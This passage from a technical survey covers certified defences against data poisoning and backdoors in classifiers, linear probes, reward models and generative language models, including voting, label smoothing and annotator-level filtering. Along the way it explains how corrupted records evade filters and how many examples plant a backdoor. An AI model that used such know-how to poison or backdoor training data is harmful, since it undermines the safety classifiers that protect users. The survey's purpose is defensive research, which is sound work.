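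If an algorithm works for every distribution of inputs, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. Converting a malicious-noise algorithm into a nasty-noise one adds at most about η to the error and keeps an efficient algorithm efficient. The conversion works because deleting some of the clean data has the same effect as changing the distribution of inputs, and the algorithm works for any distribution. The generic method of Kearns and Li therefore extends to nasty noise.

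An algorithm designed for one known distribution has no such protection. Blanc and colleagues showed this under the assumption that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. For any ratio r, Blanc and colleagues constructed a hypothesis class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η. No efficient algorithm can get even 51% of labels right for the same class under nasty noise at a rate of η/r.

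In this construction, some inputs repeatedly reveal the bits of a long code, and the labels of all other inputs depend on a secret key derived from that code. An attacker who can only add records can contradict a bit, but the learner then sees both labels and knows that the bit is in doubt. The code is designed to be recoverable even when many bits are in doubt. An attacker who can edit records can change a bit without leaving a contradiction. Because the code contains few ones, a small number of edits can turn it into all zeros, which leaves the learner with no information about the key.

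This class is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether any natural class behaves this way. They found a common type of algorithm for which the gap is small. An algorithm *ignores contradictory examples* if adding the same input twice, once with each label, never changes its output. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. An attacker who adds records can imitate an edit with two additions, one to cancel the original record and one to supply the replacement. The factor of two is unavoidable if one-way functions exist. The averaging method above ignores contradictory examples because the two records cancel. Training on the logistic loss does not, because such a pair pulls the classifier's score for that input towards zero.

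Nasty noise also undermines the common practice of training several models and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If the attacker saw the full dataset before the developer split it, the held-out part is not independent of the training part. Blanc and colleagues give an example in which selecting a model this way fails, and a more complicated procedure that works.

### Sanitization with a bound

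Developers often remove suspicious records and then train as usual. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to bound the damage that any remaining corrupted records can do. The developer fixes a region F of acceptable records, discards everything outside it, and minimizes a convex loss on the rest. Let L(θ) be the average loss of weights θ on the clean records, and let α = η/(1 − η) be the number of corrupted records per clean one.

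1. Training finds weights θ̂ with the lowest total loss on the clean and corrupted records together, so no other θ has a lower total.
2. For any θ, the corrupted records add at most α times the largest loss that θ has anywhere in F.
3. Losses are never negative, so the clean part of the total cannot exceed the whole.

It follows that, for every θ,

L(θ̂) ≤ L(θ) + α · max loss of θ in F.

The developer can search for the θ that gives the lowest bound. For example, if some θ has an average clean hinge loss of 0.05 and a largest loss of 4 in F, then adding 3% corrupted records can raise the clean loss to at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.17. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error on the clean training data is at most 17%. If F were wide enough for the largest loss to be 40, the bound would exceed 100% and would be useless.

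Steinhardt and colleagues found two image datasets that were hard to attack under such a filter, but on a set of film reviews, adding 3% corrupted records raised test error from 12% to 23%. The bound also assumes that the filter removes few clean records and that the attacker cannot influence F, but most filters in practice estimate what a normal record looks like from the same data that the attacker has corrupted.

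In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested attacks on several common filters for corrupted data, including ones based on distance from the centre, distance from neighbouring records and training loss. Adding 3% corrupted records raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%. The filters mostly scored records one at a time, and corrupted records that resemble one another can make each other look normal. A mislabelled boundary case is even harder to filter out, because its input is ordinary and its hinge loss is only about 1.

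### Linear probes and fine-tuned models

A linear probe is a linear classifier whose features are a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The language model stays fixed, so corrupted labels cannot change the features, and the hinge loss is convex in the probe's weights. A developer can run trusted, unlabelled requests through the same model to get the clean reference sample that several of these theorems require. The developer can also use that sample to rescale the activations to mean zero and variance one.

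It is less certain that the activations are log-concave, because requests on different topics probably form separate clusters, and a distribution with several peaks is not log-concave. The developer can examine this on the trusted sample. Some algorithms also test their own assumptions and return either a classifier with a guarantee or no classifier. The 2025 paper by Klivans and colleagues gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for combinations of halfspaces under any fixed log-concave distribution, and they tolerate small departures from that distribution.

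The wide margin is the least plausible assumption because it excludes boundary cases. If a probe is trained on requests about storing cleaning products, its harmful and harmless inputs will lie close together, so the constant-rate theorems do not apply to the requests that matter most. The theorems for log-concave inputs suit a probe better because they allow examples right up to the boundary.

There may also be too few training examples. With 4,096 activations and a target error of 1%, d/ε is about 410,000 examples before any constant factors, while the largest dataset Bowers and colleagues used had about 33,000. Reducing the activations to 100 directions, chosen using trusted data, would lower d/ε to about 10,000, provided those directions still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

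Filtering is weak protection against backdoors, even for a probe. If 32 of 33,000 records contain a trigger, those records must lie about 16 standard deviations from the centre to raise the variance in one direction by 0.25. Records whose trigger shifts the activations less than this would pass the filter in the numerical example.

The localization theorem requires data centred on zero and a correct boundary that passes through the centre. Reward models that learn only a linear layer on fixed features fit this assumption better than harm classifiers do. Each comparison becomes the difference between two answers' features, and swapping the answers reverses both the difference and the label. If the order of the answers is random, the data are therefore centred on zero and the correct boundary passes through the centre. The theorem also assumes log-concave inputs and labels that a perfect linear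 rule could reproduce, and honest judges who disagree about close pairs violate the assumption about labels.

A fine-tuned language model fails most of the conditions, whether used as a harm classifier or a reward model. Fine-tuning changes the features, so corrupted records that passed a filter beforehand may have a large effect afterwards. The loss is not convex in the model's weights, and nobody has shown that low-degree polynomials approximate the rules such a model can learn.

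The methods of Blanc and of Klivans and colleagues that use empirical risk minimization look more promising, because a developer could use fine-tuning for that step. But fine-tuning is not guaranteed to find the rule with the fewest errors, and the sample sizes in these theorems grow with the VC dimension, which is far too large here. These methods would also have no disagreements to work from if the model were flexible enough to reproduce every training label, including the corrupted ones.

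## Predictions certified against a number of poisoned examples

Fine-tuned language models don't meet most of the assumptions behind the efficient algorithms for linear classifiers. A developer can avoid those assumptions by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. This works with almost any training procedure, and it certifies, for each answer, a number of training examples that an attacker could add or remove without changing that answer. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the input in advance.

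### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the basic method, which has four steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training record, a whole number that depends only on that record's content.
2. Divide the hash by k and use the remainder to assign the record to one of k parts.
3. Train one model on each part, with fixed settings and random seeds so that the same data always produce the same model.
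4. Show each new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes. A fixed rule settles ties.

The hash assigns each record to a part independently of the other records. If the developer instead assigned records to parts in rotation, one inserted record would shift all the later ones and could change every model.

Suppose n₁ models vote for the winning label and n₂ for the runner-up. Adding or removing one record alters one part, so it changes at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. The answer therefore survives r changes as long as

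r ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2.

If the tie rule favours the runner-up, the gap must be at least one vote larger.

For example, suppose a developer divides 33,000 examples among 250 harm classifiers, so that each learns from 132. If 180 classifiers flag a request and 70 pass it, the gap is 110 votes, and the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same after up to 55 insertions or deletions, or 0.17% of the data. Because 55 changes could tie the vote at 125 each, the guarantee drops to 54 if the system passes tied requests instead of flagging them. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more changes than half the number of classifiers, which is 125 here.

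The developer can compute the certificate from data that may already be poisoned. If the actual dataset gives a vote of 180 to 70 and the attacker has made at most 55 changes to it, the clean dataset would have given the same verdict. But an attacker can reduce the certificate without changing the verdict. Adding 32 records could turn a clean vote of 180 to 70 into 148 to 102, which certifies only 23 changes. To be sure of a certificate of 32 after such an attack, the developer needs a clean vote of at least 189 to 61.

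The certificate applies to the input exactly as the user submits it, including any trigger, so it also covers backdoors, which guarantees about average error miss. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this assumes the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. An ordinary jailbreak may fool such models. The certificate covers only the data that the developer divided. If all 250 classifiers start from the same pretrained model, they can all inherit a backdoor from it.

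Tests that search a finished model for backdoors provide no such guarantee. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that none of the methods they tried on about 800 backdoored models reliably exposed every backdoor.

### When a changed label counts twice

The certificate counts insertions and deletions, so altering a record counts as one deletion and one insertion. If the hash covers both the text and the label, changing a label can move the record to a different part and affect two models. The vote of 180 to 70 is then certified against only 27 label changes. If the hash covers only the text, the record stays in the same part, so a label change affects one model and the vote is certified against 55. Developers could also hash the annotator's identity, so that the certificate counts dishonest annotators instead of records.

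If the attacker can change only labels, the inputs can still be trusted. Levine and Feizi therefore developed a second version of their method, in which every model learns features from all the unlabelled inputs but sees only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, this raised the accuracy of a 250-model vote from 56% to 90%. With 1,000 models that saw only 50 labels each, accuracy was still 89%, and for half the test images the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay so after 392 label changes. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model is similar, because the model already has useful features before it sees any labels.

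### Choosing the number of parts

In experiments by Bowers and colleagues, a reliable backdoor in a harm classifier took between 32 and 256 corrupted examples. The table shows the votes that would certify a verdict against attacks of this size, given 33,000 training examples and a tie rule that favours the verdict. The 250-part vote cannot certify a verdict against 128 changes, so defending against the larger attacks requires more parts.

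| Corrupted examples added | Parts | Examples per model | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 250 | 132 | 157 to 93 |
| 128 | 500 | 66 | 378 to 122 |
| 256 | 1,000 | 33 | 756 to 244 |

These requirements are probably stricter than necessary, because the proof assumes that one bad record gives the attacker full control of a model. If 32 bad records fall at random among 250 parts of the data, they reach about 30 models, usually with one record each, but it took dozens of records to plant a backdoor in a single model.

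Splitting the dataset into more parts leaves less data for each model. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest number of parts that preserves accuracy by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task. They also reduced training time by making each model smaller. Training 16 narrow image classifiers took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide classifier, though classifying the test images took up to eight times as long. A developer cannot easily shrink a pretrained language model this way. However, running 250 linear probes on the same model's activations would take little more compute than running one, because the language model would process each text only once.

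Developers can get larger certificates from the same amount of data per model by letting the models' training sets overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into kd small parts and trains kd models, each on d of the parts. Each record reaches d models, still 1/k of the total, but the developer can check how those d models voted. Changing the vote of a model that already supports the runner-up cannot reduce the winner's lead, so a record that reaches such models does less damage than the basic proof assumes. With votes split 72% to 28%, as in the example, this could raise the certificate from 55 to at most 76. The gain is smaller if the attacker can target groups of models that mostly support the winner.

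The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where the models had no pretrained features. The last two columns give the share of test images that the vote classified correctly and certified.

| Method | Parts (k) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified, 10 changes | Certified, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 50 | 56% | 70% | 46% | 19% |
| Overlapping parts, d = 32 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 50% | 20% |
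| Separate parts | 250 | 35% | 56% | 44% | 34% |
| Overlapping parts, d = 16 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 47% | 38% |

Using more parts lowered accuracy but improved protection against the larger attack. Overlap added at most four percentage points here and required 16 or 32 times as many models.

### Smoothing with random label flips

A developer can also limit an attacker's influence by adding noise to the labels. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) consider a developer who flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier and uses it to classify an input. The smoothed prediction is the most probable output of this procedure over all possible flips, and p is its probability.

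If an attacker changes r labels before the random flips, the noisy labels that result could still have come from the original ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) between the noisy labels with and without the attack. The answer cannot change while this is at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), which gives

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

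With p = 0.99, the certificate covers 19 label changes when q = 0.4 and none when q = 0.1. More noise (a higher q) reduces the effect of each change but makes p = 0.99 harder to reach.

At q = 0.1, a certificate of 32 would require the losing answer to have a probability below about 10^−49, which is too small to verify by repeated training. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead used a linear classifier fitted by least squares to fixed features, a setup that resembles a linear probe. Its score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a formula can bound the chance that random label flips push the score across the threshold.

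With 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, the method correctly classified 81.3% of test images and guaranteed that those predictions would stay the same if an attacker changed up to 23 training labels. Changing 23 labels was enough to alter more than 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions. On film reviews, accuracy was only about 79% even without an attack. The guarantees cover only label changes, so they do not hold if an attacker adds records.

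### Why boundary cases are hardest to certify

Voting and smoothing both certify predictions against only a few poisoned examples when the models disagree, which they are likely to do on inputs that take many examples to learn. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues implies that every defence has this weakness. It proposes that if an input takes n clean examples to learn, even the best defence can tolerate only about N/n corrupted examples in a training set of N.

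Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. If each model receives n examples, there are N/n models, and if 72% of them are right, the certificate covers 0.22N/n changes to the training data. If the conjecture is true, a developer can do much better only by finding a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by changing only the training method, including how they varied the training images. At similar accuracy, they could certify predictions against roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a set of traffic signs.

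Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for bell-shaped clusters, where the number of corrupted examples an input tolerates depends on how much closer it is to its own cluster's centre than to the next cluster's. By their formula, an input two standard deviations closer tolerates about 17 times as many corrupted examples as one a tenth of a standard deviation closer.

Suppose a model needs 5,000 examples to learn a boundary case. A dataset of 33,000 is enough to train six models on that many examples each, and even a unanimous vote of the six certifies the prediction against only three changes to the data. Certifying it against 32 changes would require 64 unanimous models and 320,000 examples. Splitting the 33,000 examples into 250 parts would not help, because models trained on 132 examples each would do little better than guess on this case.

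The problem is worse for rare topics. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the data, it has 33 examples, and about 219 of the 250 models will be trained on none of them. Those models have to rely on related topics and what the language model learned in pretraining. If that is enough to judge the request, the topic is not really hard. Otherwise the models may split almost evenly, which leaves a certificate close to zero, or they may give the same wrong answer. The dη bound for targeted attacks reflects the same scarcity of relevant data.

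### A stable answer can be wrong

If all 250 models wrongly pass a harmful request, the certificate is 125, the largest possible. It guarantees only that the answer would have been the same without the attack. Researchers therefore report the share of test inputs that a method both certifies and classifies correctly. That share describes the test set as a whole, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular new answer is right.

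*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* gives a method that can prove an answer correct, provided that the hypothesis class contains the correct rule and the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated number of records:

1. Among all the rules that flag the request, find the one that disagrees with the fewest training records.
2. Do the same among all the rules that pass it.
3. Return the verdict of the better rule. The verdict is correct if the number of corrupted records is below the worse rule's count.

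For example, suppose the best rule that flags a request disagrees with 20 of 33,000 records, and the best rule that passes it disagrees with 90. The correct rule disagrees only with corrupted records. If at most 89 records are corrupted, no rule that passes the request can be correct, so the request is harmful. To carry out step 1, the developer can add more copies of the request than there are training records, all labelled harmful, and run empirical risk minimization.

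No other method with this guarantee can certify more inputs. If the method cannot certify an input against a corruption rate of η, some attack within that rate could make two rules fit the data equally well even though they disagree about the input. The uncertified inputs tend to lie near the boundary. For linear rules and inputs spread evenly over a nine-dimensional ball, the method certifies more than 80% of inputs when 1% of a large dataset is corrupted. With 100 features, the same formula guarantees only about 34%.

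A fine-tuned language model is too flexible for this method, because the two counts would be nearly equal and the certificate close to zero. The method therefore needs a restricted class of rules, such as linear probes. The proof that its certified predictions are correct also assumes that one rule in the class is perfect. If no rule is perfect, the method can certify a wrong prediction, but only when every rule in the class with a low error rate makes the same mistake.

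### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and changing one token can change everything that follows. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts voting to this setting. Models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each token, and the winning token is added to the text before the next vote.

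Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. *Stability* means that an attacker cannot change any token, and *validity* means that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful continuation. Rewording a harmless answer breaks stability but not validity, so validity is usually easier to certify. For example, suppose 11 of 20 models vote for one token, 7 for another, 2 for a third and none for a harmful one. Changing two votes can tie the two leading tokens. Even to tie the harmful token with them, the attacker has to change six votes, five from the first token and one from the second, which leaves all three with six each.

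Their largest test fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to choose among 150 software tools, using 50,000 examples divided into 500 parts of 100. The median certificate against switching to a different valid tool call was 249 changes (0.5% of the data), just below the maximum of 250. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. About a third of its choices were still wrong, and a large certificate does not mean that a choice is correct.

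Running the 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but lowered the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

The certificates for preference data were much smaller. Ghitu and Wicker divided Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons into 20 parts and used DPO to train three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three models for the first token of an answer, which often determines whether the model refuses.

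| Comparisons added or removed | Prompts where the first token cannot change | Prompts where it cannot become the harmful answer's first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% | 100% |
| 5 | 45–70% | 96–99% |
| 9 | 10–46% | 26–55% |

The certified stable text averaged about six tokens with one changed comparison and one or two tokens with five. With nine changed comparisons, adding a run-off between the leading tokens raised first-token stability to between 42% and 62%. A run-off would not help a harm classifier, which has only two labels.

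Nine comparisons are about 0.006% of HH-RLHF, and a split into 20 parts can never certify stability against more than ten changes. Rando and Tramèr misled a reward model with about 212 corrupted comparisons, far more than these certificates cover. Splitting HH-RLHF into 500 parts would allow certificates against up to 250 changes, but each model would learn from only about 320 comparisons.

Ghitu and Wicker report better results for groups of 100 prompts that one attack must change together. At nine changes, at least 92% of prompts kept a safe first token. This is of little use to a developer whose attacker needs only one harmful request to succeed. The mathematics is also inconsistent, because the optimization problem, as printed, finds the largest share of prompts an attacker can change, but the theorem treats the result as the share that stays safe.

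Large certificates can also reflect unhelpful answers. When the models voted on phrases of five tokens instead of single tokens, the later phrases of an answer were the most stable, because many models were giving stock refusals by then.

Voting also helped against an attack far larger than any of these certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker corrupted about 10% of the comparisons so that a trigger made the models mention a chosen company, person or topic. Voting reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 tests against single models, in the most vulnerable case from 48.9% to 5.7%. This improvement does not follow from the certificates, because every voting model's share of the data contained corrupted comparisons. Each voting model trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so each voting model saw about a twentieth as many corrupted comparisons. The shorter training may account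 for much of the improvement, but Ghitu and Wicker did not test a single model trained for 250 steps.

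## Guarantees from trusted data and from many annotators

An attacker who controls a tenth of the annotators can do much less damage if the developer knows who supplied each training example. The error the attacker can cause then falls towards zero as each annotator supplies more examples. In a pool that isn't sorted by annotator, with the same share of corrupted data, that error stays the same however much data the developer collects. If most annotators are hostile, the developer also needs some labels from a trusted source.

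### Five hostile annotators out of fifty

Suppose 50 annotators each write and label 400 requests, and 5 of the annotators are hostile. The attackers control 2,000 of the 20,000 records, so η is 10%. If the developer merges all the records, the malicious-noise limit of η/(1 − η) applies, and the attackers can force an error of 11.1%. To do this, they choose a question that makes up 11.1% of honest requests and submit only wrongly labelled copies of it. The pool then contains 2,000 correctly labelled copies of the question and 2,000 wrongly labelled ones.

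Sorting the same records by annotator breaks the tie. The 45 honest annotators each have about 44 copies of the question, all labelled correctly, while the 5 hostile ones each have 400 copies with the wrong label.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this advantage is general. Let η be the share of hostile sources, m the number of examples from each source and k the number of honest sources. For a class with a fixed VC dimension, their method's error exceeds that of the best rule by at most the order of

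1/√(km) + η/√m,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual cost of learning from a finite amount of honest data, and the second is the cost of the attack. Both vanish as m grows.

The theorem requires that fewer than half the sources are hostile and that all honest sources draw their examples independently from the same distribution. The attacker may see all the data and rewrite the hostile sources' records in any way. If the attacker also chooses which sources to corrupt after seeing the data, the second term rises to η^(1/4)/√m. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove this increase. They also showed that a developer who merges the sources before applying a robust method loses the benefit, whichever method they use.

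### Comparing sources with one another

The method has three steps:

1. For each pair of annotators, find the rule whose error rates on their two sets of records differ most. This difference is the distance between the annotators.
2. Keep every annotator who is within a set distance of at least half the others. The limit allows for differences that chance would produce.
3. Run empirical risk minimization on the records of the annotators who remain.

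Honest annotators' records differ only by chance, so with high probability all honest annotators pass. Because they are the majority, a hostile annotator who passes must have records close to those of at least one honest annotator. Every rule then has nearly the same error rate on the hostile annotator's records as on honest data. The hostile records can therefore mislead the learner only by about as much as chance variation in m examples (of order 1/√m).

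In the example, the hypothesis class might contain just two rules, which disagree only about the repeated question. A standard bound on chance variation then gives a distance limit of 21 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The correct rule makes no errors on an honest annotator's records but is wrong on all of a hostile annotator's, so the method discards the hostile annotators. To avoid being discarded, each hostile annotator could submit at most about 85 wrong copies. Their combined 425 copies would create a tie only if the question made up about 2.4% of honest requests.

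| Examples per annotator | Error the attackers can force in a merged pool | Error guaranteed by the per-source theorem | Error from the hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11.1% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 4,000 | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 11.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

These figures are for a class of two rules. For general classes, Konstantinov and colleagues' explicit bound is 16.6% at 400 examples, even without the terms that grow with the VC dimension. At this size, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing better than the pooled limit.

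A fine-tuned language model is too flexible for step 1. It could fit one annotator's labels and the reverse of another's, which would put almost any two annotators at the maximum distance. A developer would have to compare annotators using a smaller model class, such as linear probes, or by their error rates on a fixed list of topics.

Like other limits on average error, the theorem does not rule out backdoors. If a backdoor takes 32 corrupted examples, five hostile annotators could supply six or seven each. That is less than 2% of each annotator's work, far below the distance limit.

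### Why adding annotators is not enough

The error can approach zero only if each annotator supplies more examples. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that, for any method, an attacker can keep the error above η/(8m) with a probability of more than 5%, no matter how many annotators there are.

For example, suppose a rare question makes up 0.028% of requests, so the 18,000 honest records contain about 5 copies of it. If each hostile annotator submits one copy with the wrong label, the result is a tie, and no annotator looks unusual. Doubling the number of annotators, with the same share hostile, doubles both the correct and the incorrect copies, so the tie remains.

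Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, had already found the rate η/√m for a simpler task, estimating how often each value on a finite list occurs. They proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources. Their proof uses the fact that a small difference between two distributions is easier to detect in a batch of examples than in a single example.

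Suppose an attacker wants to hide whether annotators label 50% or 51% of some kind of request as harmful. If the data arrives as single records from unknown sources, the attacker must control about 1% of it. If each annotator instead supplies a batch of 400 labels, chance typically moves a batch's percentage by 2.5 points, so the one-point difference shifts the distribution of batch percentages by 0.4 standard deviations. To hide that shift, the attacker must control about 14% of the annotators.

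Qiao and Valiant's method requires that fewer than one source in 900 is hostile, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible values. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extended the approach to classification with up to 40% of sources hostile. But its theorem requires on the order of (d/η²) ln(m/η) sources, which in the example is more than 800 annotators even for d = 1, before any constant factor.

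### What shared items add

So far, no two annotators have had to label the same item. Overlap lets a developer compare annotators directly. Suppose all 50 annotators label the same 20 boundary cases, which takes 1,000 labels, or 5% of the total. Suppose also that honest annotators independently mislabel 16.5% of these cases, the rate estimated earlier from relabelled borderline prompts, and that hostile ones mislabel them all. The majority is then almost certain to be right on every case. A hostile annotator disagrees with the majority on all 20 cases, while an honest one disagrees on about 3 and has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of disagreeing on 10 or more.

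In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017), Awasthi, Blum and colleagues proved a general version. If at least half the annotators have error rates of at most ε and all the others have error rates of at least 4ε, a polynomial-time algorithm finds all the good annotators and none of the bad ones. With n annotators and a failure probability of δ, it needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(n/δ) labels per annotator in expectation. The theorem does not cover annotators with error rates between ε and 4ε. In practice, the shared items must also look like any others, because a hostile annotator who recognizes them can label them correctly to avoid detection.

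Having several annotators label the same item can also replace a large number of examples per annotator. Awasthi and colleagues showed that if clearly more than half the annotators are perfect, each annotator needs to label only one item. The developer needs only a constant number of labels per item on average, and can learn efficiently whenever efficient learning from clean data is possible. The lower bound of η/(8m) does not apply here because the developer chooses the inputs and can ask several people about the same one.

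If hostile annotators control only the labels and receive random items, even a merged pool is less vulnerable than the 11.1% limit suggests. The attackers can mislabel only about 10% of the copies of any question, and empirical risk minimization can still find the right rule. However, Awasthi and colleagues note that computationally efficient algorithms for this kind of noise are missing even for very simple classes.

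### Learning when most of the data are bad

If at least half the data are bad, comparing sources may not reveal the truth. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies two ways to handle this. In *list-decodable learning*, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. In *semi-verified learning*, the learner has a small set of trusted examples in addition to the untrusted data.

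Suppose only 20% of the data are genuine. The attacker can fill the rest with four fake datasets of the same size, each consistent with a different rule. A learner cannot tell which of the five datasets is genuine, but it may be able to return a list of all five rules. Charikar and colleagues explain that the number of trusted examples needed to choose from such a list should grow only with the logarithm of its length.

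This works best when the candidates disagree on the trusted examples. If two candidates differ only on boundary cases, which make up 2% of requests, 100 random trusted examples have a 13% chance of including none of them. A single correct label on a disputed case would settle the choice. Blanc used trusted inputs without labels to lower the error under nasty noise, but such inputs cannot settle the choice between candidates.

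Charikar and colleagues gave efficient algorithms for many problems with convex losses. For example, if the genuine data make up a share α of all the data and have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the list contains an estimate of their mean with an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. At α = 20%, σ/√α is about 2.2σ. Trusted examples cannot make a roughly correct answer more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) therefore looks for more accurate lists, and notes that the best achievable error rate for semi-verified learning is still an open question.

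With many annotators, a developer can instead use trusted labels to identify the hostile ones. Suppose 100 annotators label the same items, and 20 of them are perfect and 80 are hostile. If more than 80 agree on an item, they must be right, because at least one of them is perfect. If 80 or fewer agree, each side has at least 20 people, so an expert's label exposes at least 20 hostile annotators, whom the developer can remove. Four expert labels are enough to remove all 80. Awasthi and colleagues proved a general bound of 2/α expert labels when a share α of annotators is perfect, which would be 10 here.

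Honest mistakes make this harder, because each expert label may also remove honest annotators who got that item wrong. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, need only a constant number of expert labels even when honest annotators err on any item with probability up to α/16. At α = 20%, the limit is 1.25%. Annotators who mislabel 16.5% of boundary cases far exceed this limit.

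Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a related task in which a manager selects good items using ratings from a mostly unreliable crowd. The number of ratings needed from the manager and from each rater does not grow with the number of raters, but it can be very large. If half the items are good, 20% of raters are reliable and the manager tolerates 10% bad items in the selection, the formulas give about 200 ratings by the manager and 2.5 million by each rater, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

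*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) also uses a trusted set, giving more weight to sources whose data resemble the trusted examples. One setting controls how strongly the weights depend on this resemblance. At one extreme the method merges all the sources, and at the other it trains only on the trusted set.

### How many labels to audit

A developer can use trusted labels to audit the boundary cases. If a share w of the boundary cases is mislabelled, an audit of n of them finds at least one wrong label with probability 1 − (1 − w)^n. Finding one is weak evidence of corruption, because honest annotators also mislabel boundary cases. The third column of the table shows how many cases the developer must audit to distinguish w from an honest error rate of 16.5%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the difference. The last column applies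 if boundary cases make up 2% of the dataset and all other labels are correct.

| Wrong labels among boundary cases | Boundary cases to audit for a 95% chance of finding one | Boundary cases to audit to rule out honest error | Random records to audit for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 19 | 299 |
| 30% | 9 | 103 | 498 |
| 25% | 11 | 243 | 598 |
| 20% | 14 | 1,314 | 748 |

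The calculation also assumes that the auditor is always right, which is doubtful for boundary cases.

Knowing who labelled each case makes the audit more informative. In the example with 50 annotators, the dataset contains about 400 boundary cases, or 8 per annotator. If the 5 hostile annotators mislabel all of theirs, about 25% of the labels in the region are wrong. Without knowing who labelled each case, the developer would have to audit about 240 cases to notice the excess errors. Auditing 4 cases from each annotator takes 200 and also shows who is responsible, because the hostile annotators get all four wrong. The chance that at least one of the 45 honest annotators does the same is about 3%.

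As the earlier backdoor example showed, a random audit of the whole dataset can easily miss a few dozen bad items. Even if the developer relabelled everything, the number of errors alone would not prove an attack. If 30 of the 20,000 records are corrupted and honest annotators mislabel 2% of items, the developer would expect 400 honest mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 20, and would find about 430 errors.

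If one annotator supplied all 30 corrupted records, that person's error rate would be about 9.5% instead of 2%. The developer could usually detect this by auditing about 90 records from each annotator, or 4,500 in total, but would also flag two or three honest annotators by chance. Even 30 corrupted records matter in the targeted attacks that Hanneke and colleagues studied, because the attacker can aim all of them at one request.

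### When information about sources misleads

The theorems treat each account as a separate source, so one person who opens enough accounts can outnumber the honest annotators. With 45 honest annotators, 45 hostile accounts are enough to void the guarantee. Hostile accounts are also easier to hide when each has fewer records. At 40 records per account, the distance limit in the two-rule example rises from 21 percentage points to 67. The developer therefore needs to count people rather than accounts, for example by verifying identities.

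Qiao (2018) proved in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* that when annotators receive different kinds of items, a single hostile annotator can make it impossible to learn one classifier that works for everyone. Suppose only two of 50 annotators receive questions about pathogens, and they always give opposite labels. One is hostile, but we can't tell which from the other 48 annotators' data.

Qiao showed that a developer can still learn a separate classifier for each honest source. If 5 of 50 sources are hostile, this takes roughly 9 times as much data as learning from one source, ignoring constants, instead of 50 times. But this method does not help a developer who needs a single harm classifier. A better solution is to give each kind of item to several annotators and check that a hostile majority is unlikely among the annotators for each kind, not just overall.

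Honest annotators may differ because they know different things or hold different values. If 8 of 50 annotators recognize a coded threat that the others miss, a filter that compares each annotator with the majority may discard the 8 who are right. Qiao and Valiant allow honest sources to differ slightly, but the unavoidable error grows in proportion to the difference.

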